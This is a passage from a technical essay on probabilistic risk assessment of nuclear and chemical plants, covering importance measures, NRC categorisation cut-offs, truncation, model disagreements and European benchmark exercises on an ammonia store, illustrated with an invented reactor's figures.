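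How a missing sequence affects the results depends on what it has in common with the others. Suppose the analysts of the invented plant overlooked a fire that leads to core damage 3.0 × 10⁻⁵ times a year, as often as all the other sequences combined. In the third column of the table, the fire destroys equipment unrelated to the diesels. In the fourth, it cuts off outside power, and the core is damaged only if both diesels then fail, so the new diesel makes this sequence less frequent too.

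| Output | As calculated | With a fire that bypasses the diesels | With a fire that requires the diesels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total CDF before the replacement | 3.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 6.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 6.0 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Share and rank of station blackout | 67%, first | 33%, second | 33%, second |
| Ratio of station blackout to small pipe break | 3.3 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| Ratio of the new total to the old | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
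| Change in CDF | −1.2 × 10⁻⁵ | −1.2 × 10⁻⁵ | −3.0 × 10⁻⁵ |

Omitting a sequence can only make the total too low, so the remaining sequences' shares of it come out too high. The modelled sequences stay in the same order relative to each other, but any of them may rank lower on a complete list.

The last two rows reverse the pattern that a shared error produces. When every initiating event was ten times as frequent, the ratio of the totals stayed correct but the change in CDF did not. When the model omits a fire that bypasses the diesels, the absolute change in CDF is exactly right and the relative measure, the ratio of the totals, is wrong. This is because the missing sequence adds the same amount to both totals, which cancels when one is subtracted from the other but not when one is divided by the other. Whether a result is relative or absolute is therefore a poor guide to its reliability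 unless one also knows what kind of error to expect.

Under the NRC's guidance, according to Drouin and colleagues, a plant owner who wants to change a rule that applies only at full power does not need a model of accidents during shutdown, because the shutdown risk is the same before and after the change. An owner without such a model can also narrow a request to exclude equipment that matters during shutdown. Both approaches require the owner to know which risks are missing from the model and what they would depend on.

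A comparison can mislead if the model leaves out fires. Fleming describes sequences in which a fire disables one set of safety equipment and its backup fails for an unrelated reason. The backup is therefore more important than a model without fires would suggest, and granting a request to maintain it less often would add more risk than the analysts calculated. He thought it extremely doubtful that older plants with poor physical separation between redundant equipment could justify leaving fires out.

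Nobody can measure how much risk is missing from a PRA, but operating experience provides some evidence. NRC staff told Fleming that roughly 20 per cent of the events the agency classed as accident precursors involved initiating events, sequences or plant conditions that PRAs do not normally model. That figure counts all precursors equally, although some come much closer to core damage than others, so the missing share of the CDF could be well above or below 20 per cent. If it were 20 per cent, the invented plant's total would rise only from 3.0 × 10⁻⁵ to 3.75 × 10⁻⁵, a trivial change compared with an error factor of 10. But if a single sequence accounted for the difference, it would rank second, above the small pipe break, and an owner working down the published list would not find it there.

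## How contributors are ranked and how rankings go wrong

Plant owners test, repair and replace equipment, so they need to know how much each pump, valve or generator affects the total risk, as well as which accident sequence contributes most. Analysts use importance measures to rank the equipment. Each measure compares the total risk under different assumptions about whether one item works as expected, never fails or always fails. Different measures can rank the same equipment differently.

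### Four importance measures

Let F be the calculated CDF, F₀ the CDF if the item never failed, and F₁ the CDF if it always failed. The table shows the four common measures for three systems at the invented plant, where F is 3.0 × 10⁻⁵ a year.

| Measure | Formula | Backup diesels | Injection | Auxiliary feedwater |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fussell-Vesely | (F − F₀) / F | 0.67 | 0.20 | 0.13 |
| Risk reduction worth | F / F₀ | 3.0 | 1.25 | 1.15 |
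| Risk achievement worth | F₁ / F | 267 | 101 | 334 |
| Birnbaum | F₁ − F₀ | 0.008 a year | 0.003 a year | 0.010 a year |

Fussell-Vesely is the share of the total that involves the item's failure. If at least one diesel always worked, the station blackout sequence would disappear and the total would fall from 3.0 × 10⁻⁵ to 1.0 × 10⁻⁵, so the diesels' share is 0.67. Risk reduction worth is the factor by which the total would fall if the item never failed. It equals 1/(1 − Fussell-Vesely), so the two measures always rank items in the same order.

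Risk achievement worth is the factor by which the total would rise if the item always failed. Without auxiliary feedwater, only the operators could prevent core damage after a loss of feedwater. The plant loses feedwater 0.1 times a year and the operators fail one time in ten, which gives 0.01 accidents a year, about 334 times the present total. The Birnbaum measure is the difference between the total if the item always failed and the total if it never failed. Like the change in CDF, it is an absolute quantity, whereas the other three measures are relative.

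Auxiliary feedwater ranks last by Fussell-Vesely because it fails only once in 2,500 demands and so seldom contributes to an accident. It ranks first by risk achievement worth because the plant needs it more often than it needs the diesels or the injection pumps.

An owner with money to improve one system should look at Fussell-Vesely, which shows that perfect diesels would remove two thirds of the risk and perfect auxiliary feedwater only 13 per cent. An owner deciding what can be out of service while the reactor runs should look at risk achievement worth or Birnbaum. A week without auxiliary feedwater would add about 1.9 × 10⁻⁴ to the chance of core damage, more than six times the plant's normal risk for a year.

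Neither ranking shows which system can safely get less maintenance. If less maintenance doubles a system's failure probability, the diesels add 2.0 × 10⁻⁵ a year to the CDF and auxiliary feedwater adds only 0.4 × 10⁻⁵. If it instead raises either system's failure probability by 0.001, auxiliary feedwater adds 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ and the diesels add 0.8 × 10⁻⁵. The owner has to know how less maintenance would affect each system's failure probability, which no importance measure includes.

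### Different errors upset different rankings

The two rankings are also sensitive to different mistakes. If an analyst overlooks shared causes of failure, the diesels drop from first place to last by Fussell-Vesely, as the blackout sequence did in the earlier example. The ranking by risk achievement worth stays the same, because that measure is calculated as if the diesels had already failed and so barely depends on their estimated probability of failure.

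Suppose the failure probabilities are right but the plant loses outside power twice as often as the analysts think. The diesels' Fussell-Vesely value rises from 0.67 to 0.80, and they still rank first by that measure. But their Birnbaum value doubles to 0.016 a year, which puts them above auxiliary feedwater by both Birnbaum and risk achievement worth. The reliability of a PRA's ranking therefore depends on which measure produced it.

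### Cut-offs for classifying equipment

US regulators let plant owners use these measures to decide how strictly to control each piece of equipment. The NRC had long classed equipment as safety-related if a plant needed it to withstand a fixed set of design accidents. Safety-related equipment receives "special treatment", meaning testing, documentation and quality assurance beyond normal industrial practice. PRAs later suggested that some safety-related equipment hardly affects the risk and that some other equipment affects it substantially.

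The NRC responded in *Risk-Informed Categorization and Treatment of Structures, Systems and Components* (2004) with a voluntary rule, 10 CFR 50.69. An owner who adopts the rule also classifies equipment by whether it is safety-significant. Safety-related equipment of low significance is then exempt from many of the special requirements. The owner must have a peer-reviewed PRA that covers at least internal faults at full power, and a panel of plant experts must approve the classification.

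The rule itself doesn't contain numerical cut-offs. Owners can take them from the Nuclear Energy Institute's *10 CFR 50.69 SSC Categorization Guideline* (2005), which the American industry's trade association wrote and the NRC accepts as one way of complying. Under the guideline, a component is a candidate for the safety-significant class if it meets any one of three conditions:

- its Fussell-Vesely values, added over all the ways it can fail, exceed 0.005;
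- its own risk achievement worth exceeds 2;
- the risk achievement worth of a common-cause failure that includes it exceeds 20.

The last threshold is higher because a common-cause event disables several components at once. At the invented plant, a single diesel has a risk achievement worth of about 6, because the other diesel would usually still start. The common-cause failure of both diesels has a risk achievement worth of about 267.

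The Nuclear Energy Institute gives the example of a valve with six entries in the PRA, three for its own failures and three for failures it shares with other valves. An analyst who checked each entry separately against the Fussell-Vesely cut-off would have judged the valve unimportant, because none has a value above 0.004. Together, however, the six values add up to 0.0108, more than twice the cut-off. The valve's own risk achievement worth is 1.7, below the threshold, but one of the shared failures has a value of 54.

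Cut-offs are partly a convention. In *Importance Measures Derived from Probabilistic Risk Assessments* (2000), the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, which gives the NRC independent technical advice, told the agency that different applications used different values and that nobody knew how these values related to the CDF. The committee preferred to base decisions on the change in CDF itself. Importance measures were a substitute for cases where analysts could not easily calculate that change. Special treatment was one such case, because the effect of extra paperwork and testing on failure rates is hard to quantify.

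The committee also pointed out that a group of components can matter even if no single member does. Suppose fifty minor components at the invented plant each have a Fussell-Vesely value of 0.004 and no two of them appear in the same sequence. Each falls below the 0.005 cut-off, but together they account for 20 per cent of the risk. If lighter treatment tripled all their failure probabilities, the CDF would rise by 40 per cent, or 1.2 × 10⁻⁵ a year.

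Under the guideline, analysts address this by raising the failure probabilities of all the low-significance equipment in the PRA together and recalculating the totals, so they use an absolute calculation to check a relative classification. In its later review of the rule, *Draft Final 10 CFR 50.69* (2004), the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards cited this recalculation and the expert panel as reasons to proceed with a trial despite the weaknesses of the importance measures.

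One of those weaknesses is that a fixed cut-off represents a different amount of risk at each plant. A Fussell-Vesely value of 0.005 corresponds to 2 × 10⁻⁸ accidents a year at the lowest of the recent American CDF estimates and 5 × 10⁻⁷ at the highest. The owner of the riskier plant could therefore relax the treatment of a component that carries 20 times as much risk as one that the safer plant must keep under full control.

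### When caution hides a risk

A high estimate for one contributor raises the total and lowers every other contributor's share, even if the estimate is high only because the analysts were being cautious. Suppose the invented plant's analysts add a fire sequence that involves none of the equipment discussed so far. A realistic estimate of its frequency would be 3 × 10⁻⁶ a year, but they lack a detailed fire model, so they enter a cautious 6 × 10⁻⁵, twenty times as much. The table also includes a cooling valve that plays a part in 3 × 10⁻⁷ accidents a year.

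| Result | No fire in the model | Realistic fire | Cautious fire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total CDF | 3.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 9.0 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Diesels, Fussell-Vesely | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.22 |
| Diesels, risk achievement worth | 267 | 243 | 90 |
| Diesels, Birnbaum | 0.008 | 0.008 | 0.008 |
| Valve, Fussell-Vesely | 0.010 | 0.0091 | 0.0033 |

With the cautious fire estimate, the valve drops below the cut-off of 0.005. Unless it exceeded another threshold, the owner could then reduce its maintenance, even though the valve itself has not changed. The overestimate therefore makes the classification less safe, although it errs on the side of safety in the total. The fire also replaces the diesels at the top of the sequence list, even though its estimated contribution is mostly an artefact.

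The Birnbaum value doesn't change, because the fire cancels in the subtraction. Leaving the fire out would distort the ranking much less here than including it at an inflated value. That would not be true of a plant where fire really was a large part of the risk.

The Nuclear Energy Institute anticipated this problem, so its guideline has analysts calculate importance separately for internal faults, fires, earthquakes, other external hazards and shutdown. The valve would score 0.010 in the internal-fault assessment and so count as safety-significant, and the expert panel could not overrule that result. The invented fire would hide the valve's importance only if someone first merged the hazards into one total.

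Masking can also happen within one category. When a cautious estimate of flooding inside the plant dominates the internal-fault total, the guideline calls for two sets of importance values, one with the flood and one without. A component that crosses a cut-off in either set is a candidate for the safety-significant class. Analysts must also repeat the calculation with human-error and common-cause probabilities at the high and low ends of their ranges, so that a questionable assumption about either does not mask a component's importance.

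These reruns seem to deal reasonably well with uncertain inputs. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards described a study by EPRI, the utilities' research body, which found that a full uncertainty calculation classified components nearly the same way as a calculation using single values. The reruns identified the one component that the single values had wrongly placed in the low class. But the committee complained that the guidance did much less to address uncertainty in the structure of the models, such as whether analysts have correctly judged which equipment a plant needs to survive a given accident.

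### Fires, earthquakes and shutdown on one list

Keeping hazards separate avoids one error but leaves the owner without an overall ranking. Under the guideline, analysts therefore also average a component's importance across the hazards, weighting each hazard by its share of the CDF. If the invented plant's fire frequency were 3 × 10⁻⁶, a pump with a Fussell-Vesely value of 0.04 in the fire assessment and no role elsewhere would score 0.0036 overall, which is below the cut-off. With a fire frequency of 6 × 10⁻⁵, the same pump would score 0.027 and exceed it.

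Here caution makes the fire pump look more important, which adds expense but doesn't reduce safety. An underestimate of fire risk would be more dangerous, because the averaging could then help the owner argue for a lower class. The guideline also lets owners treat equipment as unimportant for a hazard whose calculated CDF is less than 1 per cent of the internal-fault figure. Both steps compare totals from different models, whose errors may have little in common, and those errors carry over into any ranking across hazards.

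Not every plant has a full fire or earthquake PRA. The Nuclear Energy Institute allows simpler screening methods, but an owner who uses them must classify as safety-significant everything the analysis relies on to keep the hazard's risk low. A barrier against objects thrown by a tornado could be unimportant in a PRA because tornadoes are rare at the site, but it would automatically count as significant under screening. Two plants with the same barrier and the same weather could classify it differently because only one had paid for a PRA.

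Screening errs towards keeping equipment under full control, but it doesn't guarantee that analysts find everything. In *Improvement of the Quality of Risk Information for Regulatory Decisionmaking* (2003), the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards repeated Fleming's warning that a simplified fire analysis can miss sequences that combine a fire with an unrelated fault.

The committee also gave an example in which a wider scope changes the decision. Owners can maintain a plant's diesels while the reactor is running or wait until it is shut down. A PRA limited to power operation counts maintenance during operation as a small increase in risk. Owners who also modelled shutdown found that maintenance during operation reduced the risk over a whole operating cycle, because the diesels were available when the plant needed them during shutdown. An owner with only the narrower model would have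 wrongly concluded that it was safer to wait for shutdown, even if every number in the model was correct.

### What the computer throws away

A large PRA contains so many combinations of failures that the software usually discards those below a chosen frequency, which is called truncation. Truncation normally has little effect on the total or on Fussell-Vesely values, because the discarded combinations are so rare. But it can badly distort risk achievement worth, since a combination may be rare only because one of its parts is very reliable.

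Suppose that a valve at the invented plant fails once in 100,000 demands, and that conditions in which its failure would damage the core arise 6 × 10⁻⁵ times a year. The resulting sequence has a frequency of 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ a year, or 0.002 per cent of the total. If the analysts discard every sequence below 10⁻⁹, the valve drops out of the results and its risk achievement worth appears to be 1, as if its failure would make no difference. The true value is 3, above the cut-off of 2, because the CDF would triple if the valve stopped working.

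Fleming reported in his NRC study that this happens in practice, and that some components with a calculated value below 2 should have a value above it. The Nuclear Energy Institute recommends a truncation level 100,000 times lower than the CDF, which for the invented plant would be 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ and would just keep the valve. That level might still exclude the valve if the same risk were spread over ten smaller combinations. It is more dependable to assume that the component has failed and rerun the whole model, so that the software applies the cutoff to the sequences' new, higher frequencies.

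Equipment can also be missing from a ranking because analysts left it out of the model as too reliable to matter, or included it only implicitly in the probability that an operator completes a task. Fleming's NRC study lists these omissions among the reasons people misread importance measures. A component without its own entry in the model gets no importance value, which a hurried reader can mistake for a value of zero.

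### Comparing one plant with another

Comparisons between plants are also relative results, but the plants' estimates share less error, so less of it cancels. In the early 1990s nearly all American plant owners produced PRAs after the NRC asked them to examine each plant's safety. According to Fleming's NRC study, many experienced practitioners accepted at the time that analysts' assumptions and methods explained more of the variation in CDF than physical differences between plants did. He thought this had become less true by 2003.

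*Nuclear Plant Risk Studies* (Lochbaum, 2000) gives examples of these assessments producing very different results for similar plants. Lochbaum was a nuclear safety engineer at the Union of Concerned Scientists (UCS), an advocacy group that has often criticised the NRC. The Wolf Creek plant in Kansas and the Callaway plant in Missouri share a standard design, but according to the owners' figures, some events were 10 to 20 times more likely to cause core damage at Callaway. The Sequoyah and Watts Bar plants in Tennessee share a design and an owner. Watts Bar's calculated accident frequency was at first about 13 times Sequoyah's, but later recalculations reduced it to twice Sequoyah's.

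Lochbaum blamed the faults on a lack of minimum standards for the calculations, and wanted the NRC to stop relaxing safety requirements until owners had corrected them. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards replied in a letter that the NRC published as *Union of Concerned Scientists Report, "Nuclear Plant Risk Studies"*. The committee noted that he had worked from summaries because the full PRAs were not public, and it asked the NRC to improve access. It rejected a suspension, saying the country would lose the benefits of using risk information.

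Plants with the same reactor design can differ in their electricity supply, surroundings and operating practice, so some of the gaps may have been real. But a regulator should not have ranked the two plants on a ratio that fell from 13 to 2 when recalculated.

### Owners' models and the NRC's models

The NRC also builds its own PRA models of American plants, called Standardized Plant Analysis Risk (SPAR) models, so it can compare two models of the same plant. It made such comparisons while developing an index of safety system performance. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards reported in 2004 that the two sets of models agreed reasonably well on the CDF but disagreed on the importance measures. The committee attributed the disagreement to modelling assumptions. The NRC had to revise its models significantly before the importance values matched.

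Here the totals agreed and the relative results did not, which is the opposite of what practitioners would expect from their usual rule. This could happen if, for instance, a second model of the invented plant had the small pipe break at 2.0 × 10⁻⁵ and the blackout at 0.6 × 10⁻⁵, since the total would still be 3.0 × 10⁻⁵. Agreement on a total is also weaker evidence than it looks if analysts judge their results by comparing them with other PRAs, as Fleming said they tended to do.

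In *Atomic Speedometers*, a more hostile comparison from UCS, Lochbaum (2015) looked at safety violations that the NRC had rated since 2000 as yellow or red, its two most serious grades. For each one, he compared the owner's estimate of how much the violation had raised the CDF with the NRC's estimate from its SPAR model. The estimates were closest for a backup shutdown facility at the Oconee plant, where the NRC's was twice the owner's, and furthest apart for flood protection at Watts Bar, where the NRC's was nearly 800 times the owner's.

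These are differences between estimated changes in CDF, so they don't directly show whether the two sides agreed on a plant's total CDF or on the ranking of its equipment. The sample is also skewed, because the NRC's own risk estimate strongly influences a violation's colour. A violation that the owner considered serious and the NRC considered minor would probably not have been on the list. The comparison therefore cannot show that the NRC's estimates are generally higher.

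Lochbaum did not trace the individual gaps to their causes, but he suggested that the models were either badly calibrated or covered different things. He added that the NRC had put considerable effort into understanding and narrowing such differences. Some of the gaps may come from the same assumptions that led to the earlier disagreement over importance measures. The risk estimate for a violation also depends on a narrow part of the model, such as how often a flood reaches a certain height or whether workers could have protected the pumps in time. Two models can differ enormously there and still give similar CDFs for a plant in normal condition.

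He concluded that the models were useless for decisions until they agreed more closely. A disagreement by a factor of 800 certainly makes the models unusable for decisions that depend on whether a change in CDF exceeds a limit, though a factor of two matters only near the limit. His figures are weaker evidence against using a PRA to find a plant's weak points, because he did not test that use.

Multiples ranging from 2 to 800 can also reverse the order of the violations, whereas a uniform multiple would have preserved it. Suppose owners estimate that a pump violation added 10⁻⁵ to the CDF and a missing flood barrier added 10⁻⁷, while the NRC's figures are twice as high for the pump and 800 times as high for the barrier. The owners would consider the pump violation 100 times as serious as the missing barrier, but the NRC would consider the missing barrier four times as serious as the pump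 violation.

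## What happens when several teams assess the same plant

The NRC compared its models with the owners' models as a by-product of regulation. In a benchmark exercise, an organiser sets out to compare results by having several teams independently analyse one installation from the same documents. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran a series of these exercises on nuclear and chemical plants from the 1980s onwards.

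A benchmark can show how wrong some of the estimates must be, even though it cannot reveal the true risk. If one team estimates a frequency of 10⁻³ a year for an accident and another estimates 10⁻⁵, at least one of them is wrong by a factor of ten or more, whatever the true value is. In general, the larger error, expressed as a factor, is at least the square root of the ratio between the two estimates. Agreement proves much less, because teams that take the same failure rate from the same handbook will agree on it whether or not it is right.

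### Two exercises on stored ammonia

In the first chemical benchmark, which ran from 1988 to 1990, 11 teams assessed an ammonia store. According to *ASSURANCE* (Markert, Nivolianitou and Christou, 2000), the teams' final results differed very widely, but the exercise did not reveal the causes in enough detail. The Joint Research Centre and Denmark's Risø National Laboratory therefore organised a second exercise, also called ASSURANCE, which ran from 1998 to 2001 and compared the teams' work at each stage.

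Seven teams from six countries analysed a real ammonia store that supplied a fertiliser factory. It had a refrigerated tank holding 15,000 tonnes, ten pressurised tanks of 100 tonnes each, a pipeline, a ship terminal and a loading bay for trucks. The teams visited once and could then send questions. Each team looked for hazards with its own methods, and the group then agreed on eleven reference accidents for everyone to analyse. Six teams estimated probabilities, while the seventh, from the French industrial safety institute INERIS, used a different approach.

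Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues (2002), in *Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments*, compare the teams' totals for individual risk and societal risk. Individual risk is the yearly probability that an accident kills someone who spends 24 hours a day at a given spot. The area where this risk exceeded 10⁻⁵ had an average radius of 125 metres in one team's calculation and 1,310 metres in another's. Societal risk is the frequency of accidents that kill at least a given number of people. At a frequency of 10⁻⁵ a year, the teams' estimates of that number ranged from 20 to 2,000.

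The Dutch criterion that the project used for comparison sets a limit of 10 deaths at that frequency. All the teams therefore judged the site intolerable, even though their figures differed by a factor of 100. They might have disagreed about a real site, because the organisers had invented an unrealistically dense population near the plant to bring out differences between the calculations.

### Whether the teams agreed on the ranking

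Lauridsen and colleagues conclude that the six probabilistic teams largely agreed on the ranking of the accidents, even though their frequency estimates differed widely. The ranking is based only on how likely each accident is, not on how much harm it would do. In the first round, four of the six teams ranked the breaking or disconnection of a ship's unloading arm as the most likely accident. The other two each ranked an accident involving a different pipe first.

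The report also claims full agreement on the least likely accident, the rupture of a truck's tank, but its frequencies contradict this. One team estimated that a 10-inch pipe would rupture 2.0 × 10⁻⁸ times a year, which put it last on that team's list, below the truck tank. Another team put the same pipe first, at 7.0 × 10⁻⁵ times a year. The first team had assumed 100 metres of pipe in use for 20 hours a year, and the second had assumed 800 metres in use all year. The differences in length and hours of use account for almost the whole gap, and the plant's staff could have supplied both figures.

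The organisers then had the teams recalculate with common assumptions, for example that every pipe was 10 metres long and that ships unloaded eight times a year. The table covers the eight accidents for which all six teams gave frequencies in both rounds, and the places in the last column are out of eight.

| Accident | Highest estimate divided by lowest, own assumptions | Highest estimate divided by lowest, common assumptions | Places the teams gave it, common assumptions |
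|---|---|---|---|
| Ship's unloading arm breaks or disconnects | 1,400 | 615 | 1st for every team |
| Truck's unloading arm breaks or disconnects | 25,000 | 14,000 | 2nd to 7th |
| 4-inch transfer pipe breaks | 12 | 19 | 2nd to 7th |
| Pressurised tank ruptures | 26 | 33 | 2nd to 7th |
| 4-inch distribution pipe breaks | 6,800 | 44 | 3rd to 6th |
| 8-inch feed pipe breaks | 42 | 26 | 3rd to 7th |
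| 20-inch pipe breaks | 100 | 15 | 3rd to 8th |
| Truck's tank ruptures | 150 | 3,100 | 4th to 8th |

The first row is the best evidence from this exercise for trusting rankings over absolute figures. With common assumptions, every team ranked the ship's arm first, although their estimates ran from once in 125 years to once in about 77,000 years. At least one of those frequencies must be wrong by a factor of 25 or more, yet an owner who hired any of the six teams would have started with the same equipment. *ASSURANCE ASSessment of the Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments* (Hourtolou, 2002), INERIS's own account of the project, gives a frequency for one team that is 100 times lower than the one in the main report, but the arm still comes first for that team.

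The six teams' assessments were not fully independent, however. Two teams arrived at the same frequency for the ship's arm, 4.8 × 10⁻⁴ a year, because both multiplied a failure rate of 6 × 10⁻⁵ per unloading by eight unloadings. An error in that rate would put both results off by the same factor.

Below first place, the teams agreed much less. Three different accidents each came second on at least one team's list. A rank correlation is 1 if two orderings are identical and averages 0 if they are unrelated. For the six accidents in the table other than the ship's arm and the truck's tank, the average correlation between pairs of teams was 0.43 with their own assumptions and 0.08 with common ones. Leaving out the top and bottom of a list tends to lower a correlation, but at 0.08, one team's order for these six accidents was almost no help in predicting another's.

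The rankings agreed less when the teams used common assumptions. In the first round, most teams had assumed that the 4-inch transfer pipe was at least 500 metres long and that the 20-inch pipe was 25 metres or less, so they considered the longer pipe more likely to break. Once every pipe was 10 metres long, that difference disappeared and the estimates moved closer together. The order then depended mostly on which generic failure rate each team had chosen. As the earlier calculations for two uncertain estimates suggest, a small gap between two contributors is easily reversed.

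The widest remaining gap, for the truck's unloading arm, came mainly from one team. That team divided the accident into four causes and found failure data for only one, a mechanical break. It had to guess the figures for the other three, which included a truck moving off by accident, and most of its estimate came from these guesses. Without that team, the highest estimate would be 40 times the lowest instead of 14,000 times. But the team may have been right to include causes that the others left out, so its estimate is not necessarily the least accurate.

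Ranking accidents by risk also requires estimating their consequences, and the teams disagreed about the order of even two accidents. Five teams calculated how far a lethal concentration of gas would spread in calm weather if a ship's tank ruptured and if a pressurised tank did. Three found that the gas from the ship would spread further, and two found the opposite. For the ship alone, the distances ranged from 65 metres to 10 kilometres, partly because the teams disagreed about how much ammonia would evaporate and how much would dissolve in the water.

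The exercise provides less evidence about completeness, since by this stage all the teams were working from one list. Hourtolou reports that when each team chose its own accidents, only five of the seven kept the rupture of the ship's arm in the liquid line for detailed analysis. He attributes such differences mainly to the teams' rules for selecting accidents, not to their methods of finding them. Even so, an owner who had hired either of the other two teams would have received an analysis without the accident that every probabilistic team later ranked first.

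### A ranking that counted barriers

INERIS ranked likelihood by how many independent failures or errors an accident required. Accidents that needed only one went into the most likely class, and those that needed more than three went into the least likely. Lauridsen and colleagues call this approach deterministic. It ranked accidents involving the ship's arm among the least likely and those involving the truck's tank among the most likely, roughly the reverse of the other teams' results. Lauridsen and colleagues warn in the report's abstract that the two approaches can lead to completely different rankings.

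Counting events would also give a different ranking from the PRA at the invented plant. It would rank a small pipe break above a station blackout, although the PRA estimates that the blackout is 3.3 times as frequent. The pipe break needs only two events to damage the core, the break itself and the failure of injection. The blackout needs three, which are the loss of outside power, the failure of the diesels and the failure to restore power in time. Lauridsen and colleagues criticise INERIS's method for the same reason, arguing that the number of barriers means little without a judgement of how good each one is.

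Hourtolou describes the ranking method as experimental and says it may no longer reflect INERIS's practice. Three engineers did the hazard analysis in two days, without the plant staff who would normally take part. The warning in the abstract is therefore based on one team's trial of one scheme. It is a good reason not to rank accidents by counting barriers, but it is weak evidence about deterministic safety rules in general, such as a requirement that a reactor withstand a particular pipe break. Hourtolou still favoured an approach based on barriers, partly because he thought it easier to explain to the public.

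### Reactor systems and control-room crews

The Joint Research Centre had already run four benchmarks on parts of a PRA. *Insights from the benchmark exercises and impact on methodological development* (Poucet, 1991) lists their subjects as system reliability, common-cause failure, human reliability and the modelling of event sequences. The human-reliability exercise was larger than either ammonia exercise. It involved fifteen teams from eleven countries, according to *Survey of methods used to assess human reliability* (Poucet, 1988).

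Lauridsen and colleagues recall that in an early exercise on system reliability, the error ranges that individual teams gave were significantly narrower than the spread of single-value estimates across the teams. A team's range showed how uncertain it was about the inputs to its own model, but not how much the answer would change if another competent team built the model. The Lewis group had criticised the error bands in the Reactor Safety Study as too narrow, and this exercise suggests that the problem was not unique to that study.

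If the ranges are too narrow, a simulation will also overstate the chance that one sequence is more frequent than another, so a ranking that looks 96 per cent reliable could be much less reliable.

Human-error estimates offer a rare chance to compare predictions with outcomes. *Lessons learned on benchmarking from the international human reliability analysis empirical study*, by Boring, Forester and colleagues, describes a study that compared the predictions of several methods with how real nuclear plant crews performed in a control-room simulator. Earlier benchmarks had mostly compared methods with each other, so they could show disagreement but not which method was more accurate. Boring and colleagues also stress comparing the qualitative parts of an analysis, since a method could give the right probability of failure for the wrong reasons.

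In a later American study, nine teams predicted how crews would perform, and several of the methods were each used by two teams. This helps separate the effect of the method from that of the analyst. If two teams use the same method and get different answers, standardizing the method will not be enough to make assessments agree.

Simulator studies can check estimated error rates only for fairly common errors. In the invented plant's PRA, operators fail to recover from a loss of feedwater one time in ten, but the true rate might be three in ten. Among twenty crews, the first rate would produce about two failures and the second about six, so a simulator study could usually distinguish the two rates. But if crews made an error only once in 1,000 attempts, there would be a 98 per cent chance that none of the twenty crews made it.

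### Three claims about risk assessment

Rae, Alexander and McDermid (2014), in *Fixing the Cracks in the Crystal Ball*, use the chemical benchmarks to argue that quantitative risk assessment lacks evidence for the strongest claims people make about it. The three computer scientists, from the University of York, distinguish three claims:

- **Accuracy:** the total is accurate enough for people to make correct decisions with it.
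- **Cost-effective usefulness:** the assessment improves safety measurably more than similar work without numbers would.
- **Usefulness:** the assessment does some good, though perhaps no more than its rivals.

Rae and colleagues call the first claim false, the second unsupported and the third plausible. They argue that a method cannot be accurate unless different people who apply it to the same system get similar answers. In the benchmarks the answers were not similar, and Rae and colleagues found no studies with the opposite result. They describe spreads of up to six orders of magnitude and say that differences of more than three orders were common.

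In the ASSURANCE report, the teams' frequency estimates for the same accident differed by as much as a factor of about 25,000. They differed by a factor of more than 1,000 for four of the eleven accidents in the first round, and for two of them when the teams used common assumptions.

Calling the accuracy claim false is also a stronger conclusion than their own test of accuracy supports. An estimate passes that test if its error is smaller than its distance from the relevant limit. For example, if an aircraft system may fail dangerously at most 10⁻⁶ times per flight hour and the estimate is 8 × 10⁻⁷, the estimate can be too low by at most 2 × 10⁻⁷. At the ammonia site, even the lowest figure for societal risk was twice the Dutch limit, so the hundredfold spread didn't change the conclusion that the site exceeded it.

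Other decisions about the same site had no such margin. A planner who wanted to keep homes out of the lethal zone around a ruptured pressurised tank would have drawn the boundary at 570 metres using one team's results and at 3,800 metres using another's. The benchmarks therefore show that a total is not accurate enough for every decision, though it may be accurate enough for some.

Apostolakis argued that analysts need numbers to set priorities, but Rae and colleagues reply that nobody has compared the benefit of quantifying risk with that of spending the same effort on unquantified analysis. Such a comparison would need a measure of safety that does not come from a risk assessment. They commend a proposal to count how many distinct chains of causes analysts find with each method.

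ASSURANCE gives Apostolakis some weak support. The teams that estimated probabilities ranked the same accident first, while INERIS, which counted barriers, ranked it near the bottom. But counting barriers is a crude method to compare against, and nobody knows whether the ship's arm really was the most likely source of an accident.

Rae and colleagues do not consider the accuracy of rankings separately from the accuracy of totals. A method can fail their test of accurate totals and still rank the contributors to risk correctly, so their argument doesn't settle whether relative results deserve more trust. They don't want to abolish the method. They think that good assessments probably help people design safer systems, and that regulators cannot avoid judging the absolute size of a risk. They also suggest that commissioning several assessments from analysts with different backgrounds could be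 a good way to learn about a system, however much the totals differ.

### From ammonia to reactors

Two nuclear PRAs would not necessarily differ by a factor of 1,000, as two of the ammonia assessments did. The ASSURANCE teams had limited access to the plant's staff, and several of their worst disagreements were about facts such as the length of a pipe. A nuclear PRA team usually knows its plant much better and can use years of the plant's own records. Much of the disagreement over ammonia was also about how gas spreads and whom it kills, and a nuclear PRA deals with such questions only if it goes beyond the CDF.

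Nuclear analysts also have detailed standards. Rae and colleagues cite an American one that requires enough documentation for experts to review the work, and a Swiss one that gives detailed guidance on how plants can fail. Such rules should narrow the spread, much as common assumptions cut the gap for the 10-inch pipe from a factor of 20,000 to about six. But if the rules require a wrong assumption, the teams will agree on a wrong answer. The ammonia teams' second round also suggests that standardising inputs can bring estimates closer together without making the teams rank the middle contributors more consistently.

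Peer review may catch errors that standards miss, though reviewers can disagree too. Fabbri, Jirsa and Contini (2007), in *Benchmark Exercise in Quantitative Area Risk Assessment*, describe a third European chemical benchmark, in which national teams from Central and Eastern Europe independently reviewed an existing risk analysis of a Hungarian plant that stored sulphur dioxide and ethanol. Rae and colleagues include it among the exercises that produced differences of several orders of magnitude. The teams acted as government inspectors, which differs somewhat from peer review by nuclear specialists. But because they all started from the same analysis, they had less room to disagree than teams starting from scratch.

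The nuclear evidence is consistent with a smaller version of the same problem. In the early reliability exercise, the teams' results differed by more than their own error ranges implied. The later comparison of owners' models with the NRC's found reasonable agreement on CDF but not on the importance of equipment. Neither study supports applying the ammonia teams' huge ratios to reactors, but both suggest that a second team's analysis is a better check on a close ranking than more simulations with the first team's model.

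## How totals and rankings compared with later accidents

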